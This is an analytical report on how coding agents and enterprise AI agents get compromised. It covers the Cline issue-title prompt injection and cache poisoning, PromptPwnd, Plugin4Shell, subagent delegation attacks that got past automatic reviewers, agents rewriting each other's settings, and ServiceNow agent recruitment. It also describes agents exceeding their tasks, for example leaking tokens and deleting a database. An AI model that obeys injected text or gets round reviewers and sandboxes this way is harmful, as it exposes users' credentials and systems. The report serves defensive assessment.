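# Coding agents with access to enterprise systems: privilege escalation, cascading compromise and assessment before adoption

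## The Cline release of February 2026 and agents in build pipelines

Cline is an open-source coding agent, an AI system that reads and changes code, runs commands and calls other software to complete programming tasks. Developers install it as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program. GitHub hosts the project and its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and releases the code. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an "issue" on the project, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. On 17 February 2026, somebody used one of the project's publishing tokens to release an unauthorised version of the command-line program.

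Two first-hand accounts cover the incident. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's version, and *Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) is by the security researcher who found the weakness and spent more than five weeks trying to get Cline's attention.

### From an issue title to a publishing token

On 21 December 2025 Cline's maintainers added a workflow, a scripted job in the pipeline, that started Anthropic's Claude Code whenever somebody opened an issue. The agent was to analyse the issue and write a first response to save the maintainers time. They configured the job to accept issues from any GitHub user and gave the agent a shell, so it could run any command on the machine hosting the job.

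The workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt, so an outsider could put instructions in a title and the agent might follow them. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as instructions. Khan tested it in a mirror copy of Cline's repository, using a personal API key. The title was worded as an error message, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package in every attempt. Installation also ran a script inside the package, which the model had no chance to inspect.

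On paper, the agent had little access from there. Its GitHub token allowed it to read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was the API key for the model. But it could gain further access through the cache, where pipeline jobs save the software libraries they download so that later jobs need not fetch them again. On GitHub, every workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if the workflow does not declare that it uses it. A job cannot overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache passes 10 GB. Since 20 November 2025 it has done so immediately, instead of waiting up to a day.

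An intruder with a shell in the triage job could fill the store with junk until the legitimate entries dropped out, then save altered files under the same names. Cline's nightly release job, which ran at about 2 am UTC and held the project's publishing tokens, would then load and execute the altered files.

Those tokens were for the nightly test versions, but they could also be used to publish production releases. The two stores for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its test and production extensions under one identity. The npm registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, ties a token to a package, and Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Cline later told Khan that its production workflow required a maintainer's approval, which had helped to reduce exposure, but a thief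 with a nightly token could bypass that workflow.

### What the intruder did

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by e-mail, and tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. Cline acted on 9 February, when Khan made the weakness public. Within 30 minutes it had removed the AI workflows and begun to replace its credentials. However, the staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked the result on npm's organisation-level page, which listed no active tokens because it did not show the exposed one.

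A day later an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan forwarded the message, and Cline replied on 11 February, incorrectly, that it had revoked every earlier token.

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0. According to Rizwan, a file-by-file comparison with the previous release found only a new version number and an added installation step, which downloaded OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, and installed it system-wide on the user's machine. The Cline program itself was byte-for-byte identical. About eight hours later, at 11:23 am, Cline published a clean version, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the right token. Neither account explains how Cline noticed the problem, so other companies can't learn from them what kind of monitoring would have caught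 it sooner.

The figure of 4,000 comes from the security company StepSecurity, which counted roughly that many downloads in the eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Download counts include automated builds and repeat installations, so the figure does not support the title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. Microsoft's threat intelligence team did see a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The editor extensions were by far the larger risk, but their users received nothing unauthorised. Cline traced every extension release since December to a legitimate run of its pipeline.

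Cline and outside researchers disagree about the harm. Rizwan says that the payload was benign and that OpenClaw is not a security risk. Gooding, writing for the security company Socket in *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*, considers OpenClaw's broad system access and its links to messaging services risks in themselves. Gooding's view is more convincing, because another attacker could take control of an agent that nobody asked for and that has wide access to a developer's machine. The attacker could also have used the token to publish a credential stealer.

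Most retellings overstate what is known about how much of the chain the intruder used. The table compares Khan's work with the traces of the real intrusion.

| Step | What Khan showed | Traces of the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the triage agent by an issue title | Worked in every attempt, in a mirror repository | None direct; Khan calls it the most obvious route |
| Planting files in the shared cache | Reasoned from Cline's workflow files; Khan's own tool had done the same in earlier disclosures | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February with that tool's characteristic symptom |
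| Taking the publishing tokens | Described, not carried out | An anonymous claim on 10 February to hold working tokens |
| Publishing a release | Described, not carried out | Version 2.3.0 on 17 February |

The failed nightly jobs are the strongest evidence of a link, and Rizwan credits Khan with identifying them as signs of compromise. They also point to an earlier theft than the usual timeline implies. Cline removed the vulnerable workflow on the day the flaw was disclosed, so anyone who took the token by this route had done so by then. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after disclosure, but those eight days are how long the stolen token kept working after Cline believed it was no longer valid.

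### Which permissions would have broken the chain

Cline had applied least privilege, granting only the access a task needs, to the agent's GitHub token but not to its shell. The token's narrow permissions turned out not to matter, because the shell could reach a store that a more privileged job trusted. Rizwan acknowledges that a model with a shell that processes untrusted input in a pipeline is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

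Several other settings would each have stopped the attack at a different stage. If Cline had accepted issues only from people with write access to the repository, a stranger could not have started the agent. Khan's first recommendation was to remove the agent's shell and its ability to write files, leaving it able to read the repository and make the few GitHub calls that triage requires. If the release jobs had not used a cache, an intruder who got a shell could not have gone on to reach those jobs. Separate publisher identities for test and production releases would have limited a stolen nightly token to the test channel.

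Cline has since removed the triage agents, promised that any successor will have no shell access, and taken caches out of every job that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with a scheme in which GitHub confirms the identity of each release job, so there is no permanent secret to steal. That last change would have prevented the February release. It would not by itself stop altered code running inside a legitimate release job from publishing, so removing the caches matters as much. Staff must now also test that a revoked credential no longer works, rather than rely on a dashboard.

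### The same arrangement at other companies

Cline's configuration was known to be hazardous seventeen days before Cline adopted it. On 4 December 2025, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported a disclosure by the security company Aikido about agents in the pipelines of GitHub and its competitor GitLab. *PromptPwnd*, the original research by Daelman, describes workflows that paste issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) or commit messages into a prompt and give the agent privileged tools and tokens. Cline chose the setting that opens Claude Code's GitHub action to all users, which Daelman had called "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always extract a privileged GitHub token, even when the prompt contained no outside text, because the agent fetched that text itself.

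The worked example is Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, whose repository used a Gemini model to triage issues. Aikido copied the set-up into a private fork with test credentials and submitted an issue containing hidden instructions. The agent wrote its own access keys into the body of the issue, which would have been public in the real repository. Google's developers had passed the issue text through environment variables. This protects against ordinary command injection but not against this attack, because the model still reads the text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

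This case shows that removing an agent's shell is not enough on its own. Google's agent had no general shell and could only print text and view, comment on and edit issues. Those commands were still dangerous because the same process held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access. Neither the commands nor the credentials would have been dangerous alone. Daelman advises denying agents the ability to write to issues and pull requests, treating their output as untrusted code, and limiting the network addresses from which leaked tokens can be used.

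The vendors' default settings are safer than these examples suggest. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions do not run for people without write permission. A project can override this, but OpenAI's Codex action also needs a second unsafe setting before it becomes exploitable. GitHub's AI Inference becomes exposed when a project connects it to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. A company can start checking whether it has Cline's problem by searching its workflow files for those overrides.

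The number of companies with the problem is harder to establish. Aikido found vulnerable workflows at at least five Fortune 500 companies, but did not report that anyone had stolen anything from them. CyberScoop reported that Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while others made repairs. The figure of five is a minimum, with no total given for the companies checked, and it comes from a company that sells a scanner for the flaw. *GitInject* (2026), a study that runs attacks in real pipelines, finds that success depends on whether the sandbox (the agent's restricted environment) exposes environment variables, on the rules for outgoing network traffic, on where the checkout step stores its credential and on the exact scope of the job's token. Simulated tests miss all of these factors. A count of risky configuration files can therefore overstate or understate the number of exploitable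 pipelines.

Issues can also manipulate agents that run outside the build pipeline. Orca Security found that when a developer opened a GitHub cloud workspace from an issue, the built-in Copilot agent received the issue's description as a prompt. Text in a hidden comment could make Copilot fetch a crafted pull request, read an internal file through a disguised link and send the workspace's repository token to an outside server. Microsoft has patched the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026). Blocking unapproved outgoing connections would have kept the token inside the workspace even if the agent was deceived.

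Attackers can also use error reports to pass commands to an agent. The security company Tenet planted fake crash reports in Sentry, a service that collects them, and waited for a developer to ask an agent to fix the open problems. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all ran the attacker's command, with an 85 per cent success rate in controlled tests, and that Tenet found 2,388 organisations exposed.

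### Repositories that steer the agent reading them

An outsider who cannot post in a company's issue tracker can instead publish a repository and wait for someone to open it. In mid-2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated a version of this attack in which the repository itself is clean. As Open Source For You describes it, a developer asks Claude Code to copy a public project and run its routine setup, which installs a package designed to fail. The agent reads the error log, finds what looks like a fix and carries it out without waiting for permission, which launches the attack. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), the attack could open a remote connection to the developer's machine and put credentials at risk.

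Requiring a person to approve any command the original request did not cover would have helped, as would running the agent in a sandbox with no credentials and no access to unknown servers. Reviewing the repository first would not have helped, because the harmful step arrives only at run time, in a message that the agent treats as part of its job.

Two disclosures of 8 July 2026 showed that the first of these is weaker than it looks. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attacked the modes in which Claude Code and Codex approve low-risk commands on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the attack begins when the victim asks the agent for a security review of a third-party library. The library's documentation presents a script as a normal part of its security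 checks. The agent classifies the script as safe and runs it, which starts a hidden program stored beside an innocent-looking source file of nearly the same name. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* concludes that such models are inherently insecure and that the resulting routes to code execution cannot be closed. That may be true of the model's judgement, but a sandbox can still limit the harm, since a program launched in an empty one finds nothing to steal.

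The other disclosure, by the cloud security company Wiz, concerned human approval. A malicious repository can contain a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file elsewhere on the disk. The agent asks to edit what appears to be a project settings file, the developer agrees, and the agent instead changes the file that controls who may log in to the machine. In one test, Claude Code had identified the true target in its reasoning, but the approval box still named the harmless file. Windsurf wrote the change before it displayed the approval buttons, and Augment displayed no dialog.

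The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google shipped fixes, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's report but had not fixed the flaw at the time. Anthropic replied that the scenario was "outside our threat model" because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It added that Claude Code had shown a warning about symlinks since February. The warning is useful, but approving an edit is not consent to it when the approval box names the wrong file. A harness (the software around the model that carries out its actions) that resolves every link and refuses writes outside the project folder would stop the attack without asking the developer anything. Wiz presented the work as research, with no sign of real attacks.

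### One missing check in four agents

In September 2026, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported another weakness to business readers. It was based on *Plugin4Shell*, research that Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of the security company AIR published on 17 September. The flaw does not involve the model and requires no prompt injection.

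Coding agents install plugins from online catalogues. A catalogue can "pin" a plugin to one snapshot of its code, identified by a 40-character hash, so that the plugin can't change after review. AIR found that all four agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they received. Git, the version-control system that stores the code, allows a branch to have almost any name, including a snapshot's hash. If a branch has the same name as the requested hash, the checkout uses the branch. Whoever controls the plugin's repository can therefore supply different code while the pin still appears intact. Gemini CLI had a variant of the same mistake. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the fix is a single line that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

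Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so a swap reaches existing installations without any action by the victim when the catalogue next updates its pin. The attacker must first control the repository, and AIR cites its own earlier work on how that can happen. A plugin that it built as an experiment spread to more than 26,000 agents, and it identified 925 skills (another kind of add-on), used by 134,000 agents, that were affected by takeovers of the underlying repositories. *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes AIR's conclusion that the chain is "proven end to end". AIR had working exploits against all four agents, so the mechanism is not in doubt, but the conclusion combines separate demonstrations. AIR also has a commercial interest, since it sells a catalogue and a filter that it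 describes as unaffected. Its claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem holds only under a narrow definition, because the Cline release came seven months earlier.

AIR notified the four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code that month in version 2.1.179. OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified that fix on 12 August. Google declined to fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring, and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by the time AIR published. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its platform forbids branch names that imitate a hash. This rule protects plugins hosted there, but the researchers stress that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow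 such names.

Companies that decide on updates by reading release notes would have missed the most widely useful of these fixes. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that none of the nine entries in the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentions the fix. It also reports finding no advisory from any of the four vendors and no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, on which many corporate scanners depend.

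The plugin's code runs with the employee's own access as soon as it is installed, so no restriction on what the model may do would have blocked this chain. The useful permissions are those the agent's administrator controls, which determine who may add a plugin source, which hosts those sources may use, and whether plugins may update themselves unattended. Limiting sources to GitHub closes the branch-name route for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, but not for Gemini CLI, where the only complete remedy is to remove the program.

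## How untrusted text gains authority inside and between agents

A coding agent's harness labels each piece of text it sends to the model, and AI developers train their models to give some labels more weight than others. Text from strangers, such as issue titles, error logs and library documentation, should get the lowest label. Research from August and September 2026 found that ordinary harness features can replace that label with a higher one, so the model receives the text as if the user or the vendor had written it.

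### How harnesses rank instructions

OpenAI's models recognise five text labels, called roles, in descending order of trust: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google use four, with slightly different names. The vendor's built-in rules rank highest, above the user's requests. Anything the agent reads while it works, such as a file, a web page or the output of a command, normally ranks lowest, as tool text. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, and it should be wary of dangerous requests in tool text. Models are trained to behave this way, which makes an agent less likely to obey a stranger but doesn't rule it out.

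The harness assigns a rank to each piece of text, and vendors make different choices. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined twelve harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. They planted random strings in files, settings and folder names, then intercepted each harness's requests to see where the strings appeared. They confirmed 282 sources of text, 183 of which entered at system rank and only 30 at tool rank. A project's instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, had user rank in Codex and Claude Code but system rank in Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code.

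Outsiders can write to some of these sources. The version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues studied copied the five most recent commit messages into its system-level text at launch. Someone could propose a harmless code change with a malicious commit message, and the message would gain the highest level of authority as soon as a maintainer used the agent to review the proposal. Rejecting the proposal afterwards would not undo this.

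The instruction rank of a piece of text affects how readily the model follows it, while system permissions determine which files, commands and network addresses the agent can use. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, and nothing in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file changes them. Text can therefore rise to system rank without giving the agent any new access. An attacker often needs no new access, because the agent already has the developer's access to source code, databases and keys.

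### How delegation turns a file into a user's request

*When Context Gets Root*, a paper of August 2026, uses the term "instruction privilege escalation" for any rise in a text's rank between where it originates and where a model acts on it. In its threat model, the attacker controls only some files in a repository, has no shell, cannot alter the user's request or settings, and never communicates with the user. In each test, a user asked the agent to set up and start a simple to-do application. The malicious code was in the repository as readable, undisguised Python.

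The main route is through subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts with a fresh context to do part of a job. The main agent reads a setup file, which is tool text. The file is written to encourage it to delegate the routine step of running a script to a subagent, and the harness delivers that step as a user message. The subagent has no record that the step came from a stranger's file, and it usually runs the script as though a person had asked for it. The paper calls this tool-to-user escalation.

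Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, has the same structure. It says that a Claude model directing subagents acts as their operator or user and should treat what they send back as information rather than instructions. Text therefore loses authority when a subagent returns it to the main agent and gains authority when the main agent passes it to a subagent.

The researchers tried to reach thirteen harmful goals, including stealing a service key, deleting a database, stopping a security monitor and installing a permanent backdoor. A plain instruction to delegate was enough on five harnesses. Claude Code was less likely to follow such instructions, so the researchers listed the setup steps in one file and, in another, gave general advice to delegate clear steps.

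They reached all thirteen goals on all six harnesses, and did so again on the three harnesses that offer automatic review, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of a person. A goal counted as reached if any of up to ten attempts succeeded, so the success rate per attempt is more informative. The last column of the table covers a second attack, described below, in which the attacker plants a subagent whose instructions state the harm openly.

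| Harness and model | Delegation, success per attempt without review | Delegation, success per attempt with review | Planted subagent, goals reached out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.7% | 37.1% | 0 (0 with review) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 7 (1 with review) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61.7% | Not offered | 8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 61.7% | 59.1% | 11 (8 with review) |
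| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 64.9% | Not offered | 7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.5% | Not offered | 13 |

These rates come from small samples of between 13 and 41 attempts per entry. The difference between Claude Code's two figures is too small to mean anything, but there is no sign that automatic review reduced the danger from delegation on any of the three harnesses. In the runs without review, Claude Code's resistance came from the main agent, which delegated the step in only 13 of about 41 attempts. The subagent carried out the attack in all 13. One subagent deleted the application's database before warning the user and asking whether this was intended.

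For comparison, the researchers tried three established forms of prompt injection that stay at tool rank. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted all of them. The attacks succeeded on one goal each against Qwen Code and OpenCode, and on up to seven against Gemini CLI. With automatic review on, none succeeded. Rank probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of the delegation attacks, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The older methods used conspicuous tricks, such as forged reasoning or imitation chat markers, whereas the delegation attacks presented the script as a normal setup step. A subagent also starts without the earlier conversation, so it lacks context that might have made the script look suspicious.

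Other features also raise text to a higher rank, without a subagent. Some harnesses let an agent store a goal, which the harness sends back to the model as a user message until the work is finished. Others let the agent schedule a prompt for later. If a repository file leads the agent to store or schedule an attacker's text, that text returns at user rank, possibly long after the agent read the file. The researchers tested scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and stored goals in Codex, and reached all thirteen attack goals each time. In Claude Code, the reviewing model had to judge the resulting actions without receiving the text of the scheduled task.

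### How a planted subagent gains system rank

Developers can also define their own subagents, each in a file that contains its system prompt. An attacker who gets such a file installed moves text from tool rank to system rank. In the paper's version, the attacker first uses delegation to run an installation script. The script adds a subagent with the same name as a built-in one and changes the project's instruction file to direct work to it. Codex gives the custom subagent precedence when the names match. When the user next asks for something harmless, such as starting the to-do server, the main agent passes the job to the attacker's subagent, which alters the server's code so that starting the server also triggers the attack.

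Installation succeeded in 46.2 per cent of trials on Claude Code and in every trial on Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. The outcome of the next stage depended on whether the harm was visible to the model. When the system prompt stated the harm explicitly, Claude Code refused every time, while OpenCode with DeepSeek's model complied with all thirteen goals. When the prompt only told the subagent to call a function in another script, and limited the steps it could take, the researchers achieved every goal on every harness. Claude Code completed this second stage in 76.5 per cent of attempts, even with automatic review. If the two stages are independent, the whole attack would succeed against Claude Code about one time in three.

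A planted subagent also outlasts the session in which the agent read the malicious file. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of escalation, because text that should disappear when the agent closes can affect a whole project or everything the user does on the machine. They identified 1,761 possible routes by which text could gain authority, persist longer or both. With GPT-5.5 as the model, text reached its new position on 1,315 of these routes, and the model then followed it on 1,034. The test instructions were harmless, such as printing a greeting, so the results show how many routes are open but provide little evidence of how often a model would follow harmful instructions.

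Many of the routes by which untrusted text gains authority involve skills, which are short instruction files for particular kinds of task. Most harnesses load the names and descriptions of all available skills at system rank, and some also detect new skills while running. If text from a tool gets the agent to save a skill file in the right folder, these harnesses can load the attacker's description at system rank moments later. *When Context Gets Root* also describes this route, but its experiments do not cover it.

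### Why automatic reviewers approve

Anthropic had already described the problem with delegation in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026): inside a subagent, "the orchestrator's instruction is the user message, so tasks look fully authorized". Claude Code's automatic reviewer therefore checks a task when the main agent hands it over, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. It also checks the subagent's actions when the results come back, but by then it can only add a warning.

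The August attacks got past this design in more than a third of attempts, and the design may explain why. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic removed those contents so that hostile text could not influence the reviewer. By default, the reviewer also trusts the repository the agent is working in. A user who asks the agent to set up an application appears to have authorised its setup script, but somebody else may have written that script, and the reviewer cannot see what it contains.

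Anthropic's own tests point to the same weakness. Its reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Tool-to-user escalation creates this kind of false consent. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the mode on high-stakes infrastructure, though it found that users accept 93 per cent of the prompts they see.

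Many more people now depend on this reviewer because auto mode has become the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, August 2026). Enterprise accounts still start in manual mode unless an administrator changes the setting.

The August paper concludes that neither the models nor their reviewers prevented escalation. Its definition of escalation suggests one remedy, in which the harness records where text came from and refuses to present it at a higher rank than its source. This would be simple for a file that the harness loads directly, but harder for delegation, where the main agent reads the stranger's text and writes the subagent's task in its own words.

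Li and colleagues propose that vendors publish a "context manifest", a list of every source a harness loads, with its rank and lifetime. A company could use the manifest to see which files in its repositories have system rank and to restrict who may change them, though the manifest would not itself stop an attack. Li and colleagues are also discussing with vendors how to use fewer sources and filter out text written to raise its own rank. They reported their findings to the makers of all twelve harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and released versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline now include mitigations. In the August tests, delegation succeeded every time on a Codex version eighteen releases newer than the one Li and colleagues had studied, so the routine updates in between had not closed that route.

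### When a higher rank leads to wider access

When untrusted text rises in rank, it can also gain permission if a reviewer treats its rank as proof of the user's consent. Codex runs in a sandbox and must ask before it acts outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends those requests to a reviewing agent instead of a person. OpenAI stresses that the option changes who reviews a request and does not itself grant permission. But according to OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex internally, the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has given sufficient authorisation. In one of the August tests, a subagent asked to run a script that downloaded and started an unknown program. The reviewer correctly described what the script would do, but approved it because the user appeared to have requested it.

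Loose permission rules remove even this check. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. On their machines, if the model follows an instruction to run a Python script, the script runs without approval. Delegating work to subagents does not narrow the agent's permissions either. In Anthropic's software development kit, subagents inherit the main agent's permission mode if that mode skips permission checks, accepts edits automatically or uses the automatic reviewer.

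The change can also become permanent if the agent edits the files that set its permissions. Li and colleagues found that ten of the twelve harnesses could rewrite their configuration when running without approvals, while Claude Code and Aider still asked the user first. A configuration file can list commands that need no approval, add outside tools and specify programs to run automatically. After the next launch, the attacker no longer needs the model to follow malicious instructions, because the harness applies the new settings.

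### Agents that rewrite each other's settings

Vendors began to close that last route in 2025, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that GitHub Copilot and other agents could switch off their own safeguards. The fixes stopped agents from changing their own settings, but when several agents ran together, one could still change another's (Willison, 2025). Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, September 2025) demonstrates this attack on a developer who uses two agents on the same code. A prompt injection takes control of Copilot, which adds a malicious server to the file where Claude Code lists its MCP connections. When the developer next opens Claude Code, it loads the new setting and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings in return.

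Here, the second agent gains the permission. Copilot only needs to be able to write files in the project, as any useful coding agent must. Rehberger recommended that agents keep their configuration where other agents cannot easily reach it, and that they ask before writing to the hidden files and folders where tools usually store settings. Microsoft judged the demonstration not severe enough for an immediate fix, but told Rehberger that it might improve its mitigations.

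Six months later, the technique still worked on newer software when Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tried it with Claude Code and Codex. Both agents generally refused to weaken their own settings, and both refused when a single file contained instructions for attacking each of them, because the plan was then obvious. But when Kaplan split the plan between two files, each read by only one of the agents, each agent rewrote the other's settings. Codex's sandbox did not prevent this because it protected Codex's own configuration folder but treated Claude Code's as an ordinary part of the project. Kaplan shows that the attack was possible in March 2026 but does not report how often it succeeded.

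Kaplan calls the agents "confused deputies", the established term for programs that are induced to use their high privileges by someone who lacks them. Kaplan also compares the attack to tampering with a command shell's startup script, which does nothing until an administrator opens the shell and then runs with the administrator's rights.

Anthropic has since closed part of this route. Kaplan's planted file set Claude Code to start in the mode that skips all permission checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a settings file inside a project can no longer turn on that mode or the automatic reviewer. Claude Code ignores either setting, and if the file specifies the mode that skips checks, the session starts with manual approval. The change covers only the starting mode, so another agent can still write a CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code will load at user rank.

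Companies can go further by putting security settings outside the project. Claude Code and Codex both let administrators define central settings that files in a repository cannot override. Neither product enables these restrictions by default, and Kaplan warns that a company must configure them separately for each agent its developers use. An agent that somebody installs without telling the administrators would remain an easy target for the other agents.

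### A support ticket that recruited a second agent

Agents can also extend an attacker's reach by calling on other agents. ServiceNow's Now Assist product provides agents for IT support and other internal work at large organisations. Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, found that these agents could find and call one another by default. When a customer published agents to the same channel, ServiceNow automatically put them in the same team and marked each one as discoverable. Many administrators did not know this.

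Costello created a user who could open support tickets but could not read other people's. In the description of a new ticket, this user told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could read tickets but lacked the tools to complete the copying, so the platform brought in a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by e-mail.

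TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes this as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. The recruited agent did have more powerful tools, but it had the same access rights. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, so both agents had the administrator's access from the beginning. The attacker gained that access because an administrator happened to ask about the ticket. If an ordinary employee had asked, the attacker could have reached only what that employee was allowed to see.

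ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello made a similar point to The Hacker News (2025), calling the discovery alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI". Each customer must therefore choose settings that reduce the risk. AppOmni recommends that a person approve every action by a tool that can change records or send e-mail, and that customers put agents with such tools in separate teams from agents that read text from outsiders. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, but both recommendations use ServiceNow's existing controls. Separate teams are more dependable, because they still limit the damage when an administrator approves a request without reading it closely.

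## The Binance theft and the internal AI tool that linked employees' computers

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what is probably the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. They first controlled one engineer's computer, then used an internal AI tool to gain control of two more. Costello's ServiceNow tests had already shown that a company's own agents could help an attacker reach other people's records. Binance has not named its AI tool or explained how it gave the attackers control, so there is no basis for calling it a coding agent.

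Most of what the public knows comes from an initial report that Binance posted on X on 3 November. Anyone can check the transfers on public blockchains, but the public has only Binance's word for what happened inside its network. Binance promised further independent review of its findings, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). On 28 November it was still inviting three outside security companies to carry out audits, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, but North Korea rejects the accusation.

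### From a search advertisement to the signing service

Binance's report calls three engineers A, B and C. Engineer A worked on the team that deploys and runs the software for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency. In June, A looked online for a popular AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on a Mac. Binance "detected the anomaly, replaced the device, and rotated all related credentials", according to its report, quoted in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026). By then the attackers had learned A's role and the names of colleagues on the wallet team.

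In September the attackers approached Engineer B through a genuine job-hunting platform, where B's profile mentioned Binance. A supposed human resources officer interviewed B over live video and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win B's trust. B then had a second interview with the "chief executive" of a nonexistent company, who told B near the end to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. Malicious code in the assignment ran during setup, as in the 0DIN demonstration, although here a person rather than an agent started the setup. The code replaced part of a legitimate Python tool and connected the computer to the attackers' server.

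Binance said that its security software had missed "zero-day malware". The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that the term has no meaning and that Binance was using it to avoid blame. Binance had expected this kind of attack. In July its security chief, Jimmy Su, had described fake interviews as a serious concern, according to iProUP's *Hackeo a Binance* (2026). Su explained that antivirus tools may not flag the technical test in such an interview because each step looks legitimate, and that attackers could then steal credentials and move further into the company's network. Binance had also sent its staff simulated phishing messages every month for years, some posing as recruiters. Since it expected both people and antivirus software to fail sometimes, it needed to limit what an attacker could reach from one compromised laptop.

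On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and the internal AI tool to take over the computers of A and Engineer C, who wrote wallet software. On A's machine they found a container deployment token, a credential that lets its holder launch packaged programs on a company's systems. On 29 October, between 17:15 and 19:56, they logged on to C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A to deploy a container, and ran a script that launched the theft. From 20:05 to 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's hot wallets, which stay online to handle deposits and withdrawals, sent the attackers 233.46 million units of the currency XRP. Transfers of other currencies followed, including 18,270 bitcoin.

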